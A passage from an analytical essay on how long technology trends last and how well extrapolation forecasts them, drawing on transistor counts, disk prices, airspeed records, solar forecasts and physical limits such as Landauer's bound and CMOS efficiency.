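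Dennard's method had never worked perfectly. Danowitz and colleagues found that voltages fell more slowly than transistor sizes, and that power per square millimetre of chip rose more than 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Designers had also raised clock speeds faster than transistors alone allowed, by dividing each instruction into more and shorter steps. Without this division, the chips of 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz.

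Anyone who plotted power as well as speed could therefore see that the rise in clock speed might soon end. The trend's age did not indicate this. In 2000, when clock speed had been rising for 29 years, Gott's rule gave a 12% chance that the rise would end within four years.

Transistor counts kept growing because manufacturers began using the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip and run them side by side. Rupp, who maintains a widely used dataset on microprocessors, noted around 2015 that the top server chips had up to 18 cores. *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core* (Mujtaba, 2026) lists 256 cores for the largest chip and gives a count of 203 billion transistors. Growth from 2,300 transistors to 203 billion is one doubling every 2.1 years for almost 55 years.

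Growth may have slowed recently. Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*, gave 54 billion as the highest transistor count five years earlier, which implies a doubling time of 2.6 years since then. But the two counts are for different kinds of processor. AMD also builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon in one package, so the estimate depends partly on what counts as one chip.

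Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. The National Research Council found that the speed of programs that run as a single sequence of steps improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards. Moore's law still held, but the trend that mattered to people who ran such programs had ended.

### Disk prices after the floods

Hard disks had been getting cheaper per gigabyte for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, report that prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. Some companies had priced their services assuming that disks would keep getting cheaper, and they struggled to honour those prices.

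Muehlhauser and Rieber blamed the slowdown on natural disaster, "at least for now". A flood should delay a trend without changing its rate, because prices can return to the old line once the factories are running again, but these prices did not. Before the floods, capacity per dollar had doubled about every 14 months. Large buyers paid between four and five cents a gigabyte just before the floods and about 1.4 cents in 2022, so capacity per dollar roughly tripled in eleven years. The old rate would have multiplied it by about 700.

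So the floods probably hid a slowdown that had other causes. Packing more data onto each disk was getting harder, and mergers in 2011 and 2012 left only three manufacturers. This makes 2011 a somewhat arbitrary date for the end of the trend. An observer in 2012 had an obvious temporary explanation for the high prices in the floods, and would have needed several more years of data to reject it.

### Airspeed and its engines

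The first official airspeed record, set in Paris in November 1906, was 26 mph. An American SR-71 spy plane set the current record of 2,193 mph in July 1976. Lienhard fitted the speed of flight with a curve that rises tenfold every 30 years, or 8% a year. The official record grew at almost exactly that rate on average from 1906 to 1965, but unevenly. It rose by 26% a year until 1913, by under 5% a year from then until 1955, and by 10% a year over the next decade. Between 1965 and 1976 it rose only 6% in total.

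AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* fits straight lines to the same records, with speeds rising by 16 mph a year until 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 flew 19 years ahead of the trend, and then by 129 mph a year until 1965. The records can therefore be read as one trend that lasted 59 years, or as two trends, the first ending when progress sped up in 1956 and the second lasting nine years.

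New types of engine kept the air speed record rising. Aircraft with piston engines reached 469 mph in April 1939. Jets took the record to 606 mph in 1945 and past 1,000 mph in 1956. Piston aircraft had meanwhile nearly reached their limit. By 2017 the fastest had flown at 532 mph in level flight, a gain of 13% in 78 years.

Faster flight was already possible when the record stopped at 2,193 mph. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had flown at more than twice that speed in 1967. Lienhard thought the record stopped for lack of motive, because aircraft had become so fast that starting, stopping and turning determined how long a journey took. He wrote this only three years after the last record, and his explanation still looks right nearly half a century later.

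He was less successful with land travel. Speeds had roughly followed one trend for two centuries, and he thought they might keep rising along it. On that trend, the land speed record would by now have passed 2,000 mph, but it has been 763 mph since 1997.

### How a broad trend outlasts its parts

A single technology often follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then little as the design nears its limits. If engineers switch to a new technology each time the old one stalls, the best available performance can keep rising. Calculating speed rose in this way as mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits.

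Computing had an advantage here because a chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Doubling them roughly doubles the computation the chip can do, as long as the work can be divided. Fitting twice as many parts to a car would not double its range.

An invented example shows how this affects forecasts based on age. Suppose each technology improves steadily for 20 years and then stalls, and that a successor is ready in time in 80% of cases. Consider a broad trend that is 65 years old and five years into its fourth technology. It is sure to last another 15 years, after which it has a 20% chance of ending. Gott's rule gives it a 94% chance of lasting four more years based on the age of the broad trend, but 56% based on the age of the current technology. Whether the trend continues after the current technology stalls depends on whether a successor is ready, which neither age indicates.

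Broad trends may also look more durable than they are, because people can choose which measure to follow after seeing what happened. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting exponential progress in computing, knew that clock speed had stalled and usually emphasized computations per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber think this is perfectly reasonable, since buyers care about what they get for their money. Switching measures can still mislead anyone counting how long trends last, because a trend that continues only under a new measure is weaker evidence of durability than one whose measure was fixed in advance.

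### Trends that sped up

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth in computing had ever been steady at all. They used six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation, three measuring performance and three measuring performance per dollar. Five of the six went back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted the curve

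y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants estimated from the data. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential, with a constant doubling time. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. For example, a doubling time that fell from four years in 1950 to two in 2000 would reach zero in 2050, when performance would become infinite.

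In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin. Since infinite performance is impossible, any trend that followed this curve would have to end before the critical date. But the estimates of that date were too uncertain to be useful.

A different curve, made of two exponentials joined at a single break, fitted about equally well. It scored better on five of the six series once the scoring allowed for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which curve was right. If the smooth curve is right, the growth rate was always changing, so no trend in this report's sense ever began and its age is undefined. If the broken curve is right, one steady trend ended when growth sped up, and another began. Nagy and colleagues suspected that the broken curve would predict badly, because if a series can break once, it could break again.

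*Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) instead reports that technologies in different fields improve at anything from 3.1% to 65% a year, with each rate roughly constant over time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews a dozen or so studies and also concludes that individual technologies improve at constant rates over the long term. These constant rates are compatible with acceleration across all technologies if newer technologies tend to improve faster than the ones they replace. Both works help little with durations, because they measure how fast technologies improve and not how long each rate lasted.

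Sudden speed-ups are easier to date. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Some of them began a period of faster growth. For example, the temperature record for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, rose slowly from 1911 until the late 1980s, when a new family of ceramics raised it from about 30 to 125 degrees above absolute zero in two years.

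Grace also describes a trend that approached an impossible date like the one Nagy and colleagues calculated. The size of British warships grew faster and faster, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any before it, appeared shortly before that date and was a commercial failure. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

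### The trends running in 2000

The table below follows seven trends that were all running at the start of 2000. Using the same date for all of them avoids comparing a trend's whole life with an age picked afterwards. Five of the trends come from the first table. The other two, for the energy of particle accelerators and the intensity of artificial light, come from AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). "At least" marks trends that were still running when their data ended.

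| Trend | Age in 2000 | Further years |
|---|---|---|
| Computations per unit of energy | 54 | about 4 |
| Processor clock speed | 29 | 4 |
| Transistors per chip | 25 | at least 26 |
| Particle accelerator energy | 20 | at least 10 |
| Disk capacity per dollar | 19 | 11 |
| Light intensity | 5 | at least 10 |
| Memory per chip | 2 | 6 |

Gott's rule predicts that half of these trends should at least double their age. Three did (transistors, light and memory), three did not, and accelerators are undecided. This even split matches the prediction, but it depends on dating the transistor trend from 1975, which is doubtful. If the trend began with the first microprocessor in 1971, it was 29 years old in 2000 and has not yet doubled that age.

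The rule also implies that older trends should tend to continue for longer. The seven trends form 21 pairs. The older trend continued for longer in five pairs and the younger one in ten. One pair is tied, and five are undecided because of unfinished trends. The younger trends' lead is weak evidence against a Lindy effect because it depends on counting energy efficiency and clock speed separately, although they ended for the same reason at about the same time. Counting them as one trend, with the age of clock speed, leaves five pairs in favour of the older trend, five in favour of the younger and five undecided. This test therefore shows no relationship between age and remaining life.

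The seven trends ran for at least 71 years in total after 2000 and four of them ended, so the hazard was about 5.6% a year and the mean remaining life about 18 years. Leaving out the three unfinished trends would cut that mean to just over six years. At a hazard of 5.6% a year, a trend has an 80% chance of lasting four more years. With so few endings, the 95% interval for this chance runs from 56% to 94%, even if the hazard is constant and the trends are independent.

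The interval does not include the error from how the trends were chosen. Transistor counts are on the list because Moore's law became famous for lasting despite repeated predictions of its end, and people rarely name laws after trends that soon fail. Memory and disks are on the list partly because Muehlhauser and Rieber were looking for exceptions to exponential growth. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

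### A larger set of durations

The AI Impacts page that supplied the accelerator and light series is the closest thing to a dataset of trend durations. It covers eleven measures of technology, including tractor efficiency, bridge spans, building heights and the altitude record. It lists 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which averaged 21 years. Progress resumed after most of the plateaus. Its suggested causes for the plateaus include physical limits, exhausted designs, price changes, regulation and the diversion of research during the Second World War.

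AI Impacts did no statistical analysis, but its dates allow a rough one. They give 24 periods of progress, one more than AI Impacts counted, and six of these were still running when the data ended. Grouping the years by how long progress had already lasted gives the following hazards.

| Age of the period of progress | Years observed | Stops | Hazard a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 219 | 5 | 2.3% |
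| 10 to 20 years | 113 | 10 | 8.8% |
| Over 20 years | 134 | 3 | 2.2% |

The low hazard in the first ten years is partly an artefact, because people looking for trends on a chart are unlikely to count a rise that lasts only two or three years. The hazard also fell after year 20. If it had stayed at 8.8%, we would expect about twelve stops in the 134 years of progress observed after that age, but there were only three. This is some evidence that trends become less likely to stop once they pass 20 years, or that the ones that last that long were less likely to stop from the start. But the evidence comes from five long periods, and the age bands were chosen after seeing the data.

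Across trends of all ages, there were 18 stops in 466 years, or 3.9% a year, which gives a trend an 86% chance of lasting another four years. That estimate is probably too high for a forecaster who needs the growth rate to stay the same. AI Impacts looked for visible plateaus, so a trend that slowed from 59% to 41% a year, as memory chips did in 1998, could count as uninterrupted progress. It also missed some plateaus. Its page shows none for bridge spans after 1982, although Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge held the record from 1998 to 2022.

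How long the trend in land speed lasted depends heavily on how a trend is defined. Lienhard saw one trend lasting two centuries, but AI Impacts found three plateaus in the twentieth century alone, of 12, 24 and 27 years. A forecaster in 1939 who extrapolated Lienhard's trend would have been roughly right about speeds in the 1960s, but would have waited 24 years for progress to resume.

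## How extrapolated trends performed as forecasts

Researchers measure how wrong a forecaster would have been to extend a trend by hindcasting, which means forecasting from data up to a past date and scoring the result against what followed. A list of trends and their end dates can't replace this test, because it shows only how long growth rates have held. A trend can keep its average rate and still deviate far from the trend line, while a modest change of rate may add little error to a short forecast.

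Suppose a product's price record runs from 1980 to 2010. A researcher fits a trend to the prices from 1980 to 1985, extends it to every later year and records each error. The researcher then moves the fitting period forward one year at a time, repeating the process until the record runs out. This yields 325 forecasts, but they overlap heavily. An unexpected price change in 1995 throws off every forecast that spans that year, so a reliable test needs many products.

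Hindcasting is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits past data, because a formula with enough adjustable parameters can match every fluctuation in that data and still forecast badly.

### Sixty-two technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, hindcast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. Each record covered 10 to 39 years. They compared six formulas, three of which use a single cause:

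- Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage a year.
- Wright's law has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles.
- Goddard's law ties cost to the number of units made each year, because large factories are cheaper per unit.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

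The near tie follows from a relationship Devendra Sahal described in 1979. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−at), then eliminating t makes cost proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every record, so the two laws made nearly the same forecasts. They would disagree if growth in production changed, because Wright's law would then predict a different rate of cost decline, while Moore's would predict the same rate as before. This case matters most to a forecaster worried about the end of a trend, but the data contained too few examples to show which law handles it better.

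Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts. It gives the cost at a given level of production, so the hindcasts used production figures that nobody had at the time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later test of the same law, likewise assumes that future production is known, but a real forecaster would have to predict it first.

The errors grew with the horizon. Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

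The choice of technology mattered much more than the choice of formula. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

### A trend that wanders

In that study a trend was a line with temporary deviations, so an unusually high price said nothing about later prices. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a random walk with drift instead. Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock:

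y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where y is the logarithm of the price, μ is the drift and n is the shock. Next year's change starts from wherever this year's shock left the price, so shocks never fade. After the Thai floods, for example, a fitted line would have had disk prices dropping back to their old path. A random walk would have had them falling at the old rate from their new, higher level. Both forecasts would have been too low, because the rate itself had changed.

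The model gives a formula for the likely size of a forecast's error. Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes the forecaster uses, and h the number of years ahead. We assume for now that the shocks are independent.

1. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past changes. Each has variance K², so the average has variance K²/m.
2. Any error in the drift recurs every year. After h years it is h times as large, which gives a variance of h²K²/m.
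3. Meanwhile h new shocks arrive, and together they have variance hK².
4. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to **K² × (h + h²/m)**.

The h term comes from future shocks, and more past data cannot reduce it. The h²/m term comes from not knowing the true drift, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon h equals the record length m. Future shocks cause most of the error over shorter horizons, and uncertainty about the drift causes most of it over longer ones.

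In a ten-year forecast with K equal to 0.1, a typical shock moves the price by about 10%. With 5 years of history, h + h²/m is 10 + 20 = 30. The standard deviation of the error is then 0.1 × √30, or 0.55, and the outcome has a 95% chance of lying within a factor of 2.9 of the forecast. With 40 years of history, h + h²/m is 12.5 and the factor is 2.0. A forecaster who knew the drift exactly could reduce the factor only to 1.9.

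The forecaster must also estimate K from this short record. Allowing for error in that estimate raises the factor from 2.9 to 4.6 with 5 years of history, but barely changes it with 40.

### What 6,391 forecasts showed

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts, each up to 20 years ahead and based on only five past changes. Transistor costs had fallen by about 39% a year and American milk prices by about 2%, so raw errors were not comparable. They therefore divided each error by the size the formula predicted for that technology and horizon. If the model was right, all the rescaled errors should follow a single known distribution.

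The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the prediction. Shocks were not independent, since a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another. The formula matched the errors at nearly all horizons once 63% of each year's shock carried over into the next year's change. However, the researchers chose 63% to produce that match, and averaging direct estimates from the separate technologies gave only 25%. The evidence for the shape of the error growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

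Forecasts based on longer histories were more accurate. As the number of past changes used rose from 4 to 16, the errors fell about as much as they would if each technology's drift were constant. If growth rates had changed often, old data would have been misleading and longer histories would have helped less. This is evidence that a long steady record deserves more trust than a short one, and it doesn't depend on assuming that we are observing the trend at an ordinary moment. However, the test with 16 changes could include only technologies with at least 18 years of data.

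The selection of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The researchers used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, so they excluded nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster partway through that record could not have known to exclude it. The economist William Nordhaus raised a related objection to the earlier study in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*. He said that technologies that fail in the market never enter such datasets, so the laws cannot predict the course of very young technologies.

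The paper also contains a true forecast, which avoids this problem. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the researchers expected the price to keep falling by roughly 10% a year. Their formula gives a median of about 30 cents for 2023, in 2013 dollars. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual figure at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, or about 23 cents in 2013 dollars. The median was impressively close for a ten-year forecast. The price also fell inside the 95% range, but this is much less impressive because the range ran from about 7 cents to nearly $1.30 and so included a price rise. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the 95% ranges forecast by this method.

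### Gradual drift and sudden ends

The expression 1 + h/m occurs in both this error formula and Gott's rule, so in both a longer past supports a longer forecast. The variance is K²h × (1 + h/m). If m is also the trend's age, the trend has a 1/(1 + h/m) chance of lasting h more years under Gott's rule. When h equals m, uncertainty about the drift doubles the variance, and the chance of survival is one half.

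The resemblance is only formal, because the random walk and Gott's rule describe different ways a forecast can fail. In the random walk, the true growth rate never changes, but shocks gradually carry the quantity away from the line. Gott's rule is about when the growth rate changes, and does not predict how far the quantity will then be from the line.

Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, with K equal to 0.2. For four years ahead, the random walk gives median growth of 16-fold, a 95% range from 6-fold to 43-fold, and practically no chance of twofold growth or less. But Gott's rule gives a 12.5% chance that the trend ends within a year, and if growth then stopped altogether, the quantity would at most double. A forecast based only on the random walk omits this risk. Gott's rule gives the doubling a 64% chance of continuing for four years, however uneven the record is,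 but it doesn't account for the chance that the trend continues and bad luck still keeps the quantity below some target.

I would combine these methods rather than treat them as rivals, but that also requires an estimate of the growth rate after the trend ends. The world average was a fair guess for countries after a spell of rapid growth, but nobody has a comparable figure for most technologies. The version of the formula fitted to real errors gives some protection against breaks in trend, because the 53 records include several clear ones, which enlarged the errors used in the fit.

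Progress in some fields seems to come in short bursts with gaps between them. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied 1.74 million electronic components from distributors' catalogues. They counted an advance when the best products on some measure had improved by at least 26% since the last observation. In the 29 measures they examined most closely, 49 of 63 bursts lasted a single year. The gaps between bursts, like the pause between generations of AI chips, can look like the end of a trend.

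They also tried to forecast whether each of 204 measures would advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about products and manufacturers to four about the measure's own history made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years from 2005 to 2023. When the larger model put the chance of an advance at 30% to 40%, advances followed only 10% of the time. So extra information can make forecasts worse if a forecaster has too little data to learn how to use it. The indicators came from catalogues and didn't include prices or sales, so better knowledge of causes might still help.

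### Forecasts that flattened too soon

Every rapid rise must slow eventually, and forecasters who know this often predict that it will slow immediately. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, is the best-known example. In 2014, its scenario for high use of renewables had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from an earlier projection of 11%. Evans and Viisainen (2024) report in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* that the agency's 2024 figures had solar output quadrupling by 2030 and solar becoming the largest source of electricity by 2033. If total generation grows by 4% a year from about 30,000 terawatt-hours, a quadrupling from 2023 would bring solar to about 16% of electricity in 2030, twenty years earlier than in the 2014 scenario.

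*Beyond 2050* (2025) notes that earlier IEA scenarios consistently underestimated the exponential growth of solar capacity. A chart in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows that successive outlooks projected yearly installations to level off near their latest value, while actual installations kept rising.

The IEA's latest outlook also shows annual solar additions levelling off. It projects an average of 540 gigawatts a year through 2035, according to pv magazine, or 650 in the higher of the two scenarios described in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* reports that the world added over 600 gigawatts in 2025.

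The agency's forecast of a slowdown could be right this time. China installed more than half of the 2025 total, and developers there were hurrying to finish projects before less favourable pricing rules took effect. The agency also cites the difficulty of adding more solar power to electricity grids. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates, so growth must slow before then. The agency's record of forecasting slowdowns too early is a good reason to distrust its timing, but it doesn't prove that the latest forecast is also too early.

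Some pessimism about solar comes from old data rather than from expecting the trend to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their cost forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 of the large models used in climate policy. Their median forecast for solar costs was lower than 85% of the scenarios. Most of the gap closed when they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting costs. When a trend moves fast, data a few years old can distort a forecast as much as a wrong assumption about the future.

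The United Nations (UN) made a similar mistake with falling birth rates. Astral Codex Ten shows a series of UN projections in which the decline repeatedly slows soon after the projection begins, while actual rates kept falling. South Korea's rate may since have levelled off, but those of Colombia and Chile were still falling. A birth rate can't fall below zero, so the decline had to slow eventually, but this limit can't be used to predict when. The post picked these cases as famous failures, so they don't show how often the UN was right to expect a decline to slow.

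### A line that ran too long

Farmer and Lafond made the opposite error about solar power at almost the same time as the IEA's 2014 scenario. The world's use of solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and made up 0.22% of all energy use, while total energy use was growing by 2.6% a year. They asked when solar would reach 20% if both trends continued:

0.0022 × 1.425^t = 0.2 × 1.026^t.

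The answer is 13.7 years, or 2027. They offered this as a point of comparison and gave no error range.

Growth did not stay at 42.5% a year. Solar generation grew by 30% in 2024, which pv magazine's *Solar generation grew by 30% in 2024, says IEA* (2025) describes as the highest rate since 2017. Even if growth had held at 42.5% until the end of 2017 and then run at 30% every year, output in 2024 would have been only 53% of what the extrapolation implied. Gott's rule at least allowed for this, since it gives a 30-year-old trend a 31% chance of ending within 13.7 years.

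Whether this counts as a break depends on the measure. Baumgärtner and Farmer, relying on *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, 2024), find no statistically significant departure from exponential growth in solar *capacity* over about forty years. National records vary so much from year to year that a fall in growth from 42% to 30% could easily go unnoticed, but it changes a 14-year forecast by a factor of more than three. In a starker case, Farmer and Lafond themselves point out that extending the growth of nuclear power from 1980 would have produced a far too optimistic forecast.

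The price of solar modules, meanwhile, kept falling at its old rate or slightly faster. A forecaster who knew that solar was a thriving technology would still have needed to know which of its trends to extend. The researchers had already written that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

### Forecasting the bend itself

A forecaster can fit an S-curve instead of extending a straight line. In August 2026, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues published S-curve hindcasts for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead and even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level.

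That is much better than the history of early bends would suggest, but the 120 technologies had all completed their rise. A forecaster watching a new technology cannot know whether it is at 5% or 50% of its rise. The method's forecast for solar reflects this uncertainty, with a 90% range for 2050 of 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year. The median of 85,000 is about as much useful energy as the world consumes today from all sources.

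The trend in a total can slow even when the trends in its parts stay the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs have not fallen. If both patterns continue, the other costs will make up more and more of the total, and the cost of wind electricity will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who knew only the total cost and the age of its trend could not predict this slowdown.

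## Estimating a trend's end from physical and economic limits

The floor under the cost of wind power is a limit that a forecaster can calculate long before the cost reaches it. A forecaster who can estimate such a limit for a growing quantity can turn it into a date. If the quantity now stands at Q, grows at a rate r and cannot pass L, the time left is

**t = ln(L/Q) / r**,

where r is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, or 0.69 for a quantity that doubles every year. The trend's age plays no part.

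Because the formula takes the logarithm of the limit, a large error in the limit can change the estimated date only slightly. In the table, a forecaster estimates the limit at 1,000 times the present level, when it is really 10,000 times.

| Growth a year | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 10,000 times | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 4.3 | 5.7 | 1.4 years |
| Twofold | 10 | 13 | 3.3 years |
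| 40% | 21 | 27 | 7 years |
| 3% | 234 | 312 | 78 years |

For fast trends, an error in the growth rate usually shifts the estimated end date more than an error in the limit does. In the earlier example of training compute, halving the yearly growth factor delayed a thousandfold increase by 3.2 years, more than twice the delay from a tenfold error in the limit.

Sometimes the limit also grows. If it grows at a rate q, the time left is ln(L/Q)/(r − q). Suppose a product uses a tenth of the world's supply of some material, and the amount it uses doubles every year. It will need the entire supply in 3.3 years if supply is fixed, and in 4.5 years if supply grows by 20% a year. Farmer and Lafond's solar calculation had this form because total energy use was growing too.

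The formula also assumes that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. Most trends slow down well before that, so even a correct limit gives only the latest date the trend can end.

### What makes a limit binding

Most limits that forecasters cite are weaker than laws of nature. Many apply only to one design, as the limits of piston engines did, and stop mattering when engineers change the design. Supply limits, such as the number of chip factories, tend to restrict how fast a quantity can grow rather than how large it can get, because companies can build more factories.

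Limits on money or willingness depend on what people think further progress is worth. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) argues that these limits always come before physical ones. As a technology nears its physical limit, each further gain costs more than the last, and at some point buyers stop paying. The article quotes Intel co-founder Robert Noyce, who wrote in 1977 that economics was more likely than physics to limit miniaturization.

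Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, estimated an economic limit on the chip industry's growth. Industry sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On trend, they would reach 1% around 2005, 10% around 2025 and all of world output by the middle of the century. Growth therefore had to slow, but the timing was hard to estimate. Moore would have been surprised by a share much above 1%. Someone who thought 10% possible would have put the slowdown 20 years later, because the share was growing by only about 12% a year.

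### The energy cost of a calculation

Under Rolf Landauer's 1961 principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) calculates this minimum as 2.87 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), the best logic gates typically release 100,000 times the minimum.

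Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, it would reach Landauer's bound in 45 years, or in 25 at the faster rate that held before 2000. The bound is therefore too distant to affect most forecasts. It also applies only to operations that erase information. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) lists reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, among the technologies that might avoid this limit.

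A closer limit comes from CMOS, the transistor technology behind almost all of today's processors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it in four steps:

1. Switching a transistor reliably takes at least 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, which is 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum.
2. One operation on 4-bit numbers switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. The lower figure comes from a simple multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time.
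3. Each switch also charges a short wire. The energy this takes is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage, which they put at 0.1 to 0.6 volts.
4. Drawing values at random from all these ranges, and adding the energy for transistors and wires, gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule.

Operations on 16-bit numbers take about 16 times as much energy, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading AI chips, performed 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so efficiency could improve 207-fold before reaching the limit.

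With a doubling every 2.7 years, the formula gives an end date for that improvement of about 2044, 21 years after 2023. The estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five), which moves the date by about six years either way. Much of this uncertainty comes from the voltage. If wires use most of the energy, assuming 0.1 volts instead of 0.6 changes the limit 36-fold and the date by 14 years.

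A limit on energy efficiency also limits how much computation a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, a buyer would still pay for power. With chips 207 times as efficient, the same work would use about $15 of electricity, so computation per dollar could rise at most about 2,200-fold unless electricity became cheaper. At the 49% annual growth that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, that rise would take 19 years.

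The estimate covers only ordinary digital CMOS, not reversible logic, optical connections, analogue chips or designs that compute inside the memory. Work published in 2026 mostly concerns the more distant bound. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calls it an open question whether chips will reach the efficiency of the human brain or stall well short of it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats Landauer-scale limits as benchmarks far beyond current hardware.

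### Predicted ends of Moore's law

Engineers have been calculating limits for chips since the 1970s, so there is a long record of predictions to check. Many of them concern optical lithography, the process that uses light to print circuits on silicon. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes the limits experts predicted for it in 1977 and around the time the paper was written. *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap* (Levinson, 2002) gives a later prediction.

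Other predictions were about Moore's law as a whole. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, passed on a colleague's estimate. Burt (2009), in *Moore's Law Reaching End of Life, Study Says*, reported a forecast by the research company iSuppli, and MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported one from the industry's own roadmap. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, or 1,000 nanometres.)

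| Made | What would end, and why | Expected end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Optical lithography, because light could not print features below 1.4 microns | 1980s | Engineers printed much smaller features with light |
| 1994 | Optical lithography, for the same reason, at 0.2 microns | 1997–98 | Chipmakers still used it for the 14-nanometre generation |
| 1997 | Moore's law, because insulating layers would be a few molecules thick | 2017 | New materials replaced the insulator, and transistor counts kept rising |
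| 2002 | Optical lithography, unless someone made a major invention | The 45-nanometre generation | Engineers put water under the lens and carried on |
| 2009 | Moore's law, because tools for features under about 20 nanometres would cost too much | About 2014 | Chipmakers bought the tools |
| 2016 | The shrinking of transistors, because it would no longer pay | 2021 | Transistors almost stopped shrinking, but chips kept gaining them |

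The 1977 prediction shows how a limit can rest on sound physics and still be wrong. The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print is

k × wavelength / numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures the size of the lens and k depends on the rest of the process. Experts took k to be 1, the shortest usable wavelength to be 0.24 microns and the largest usable aperture to be 0.167. That gives 1.44 microns.

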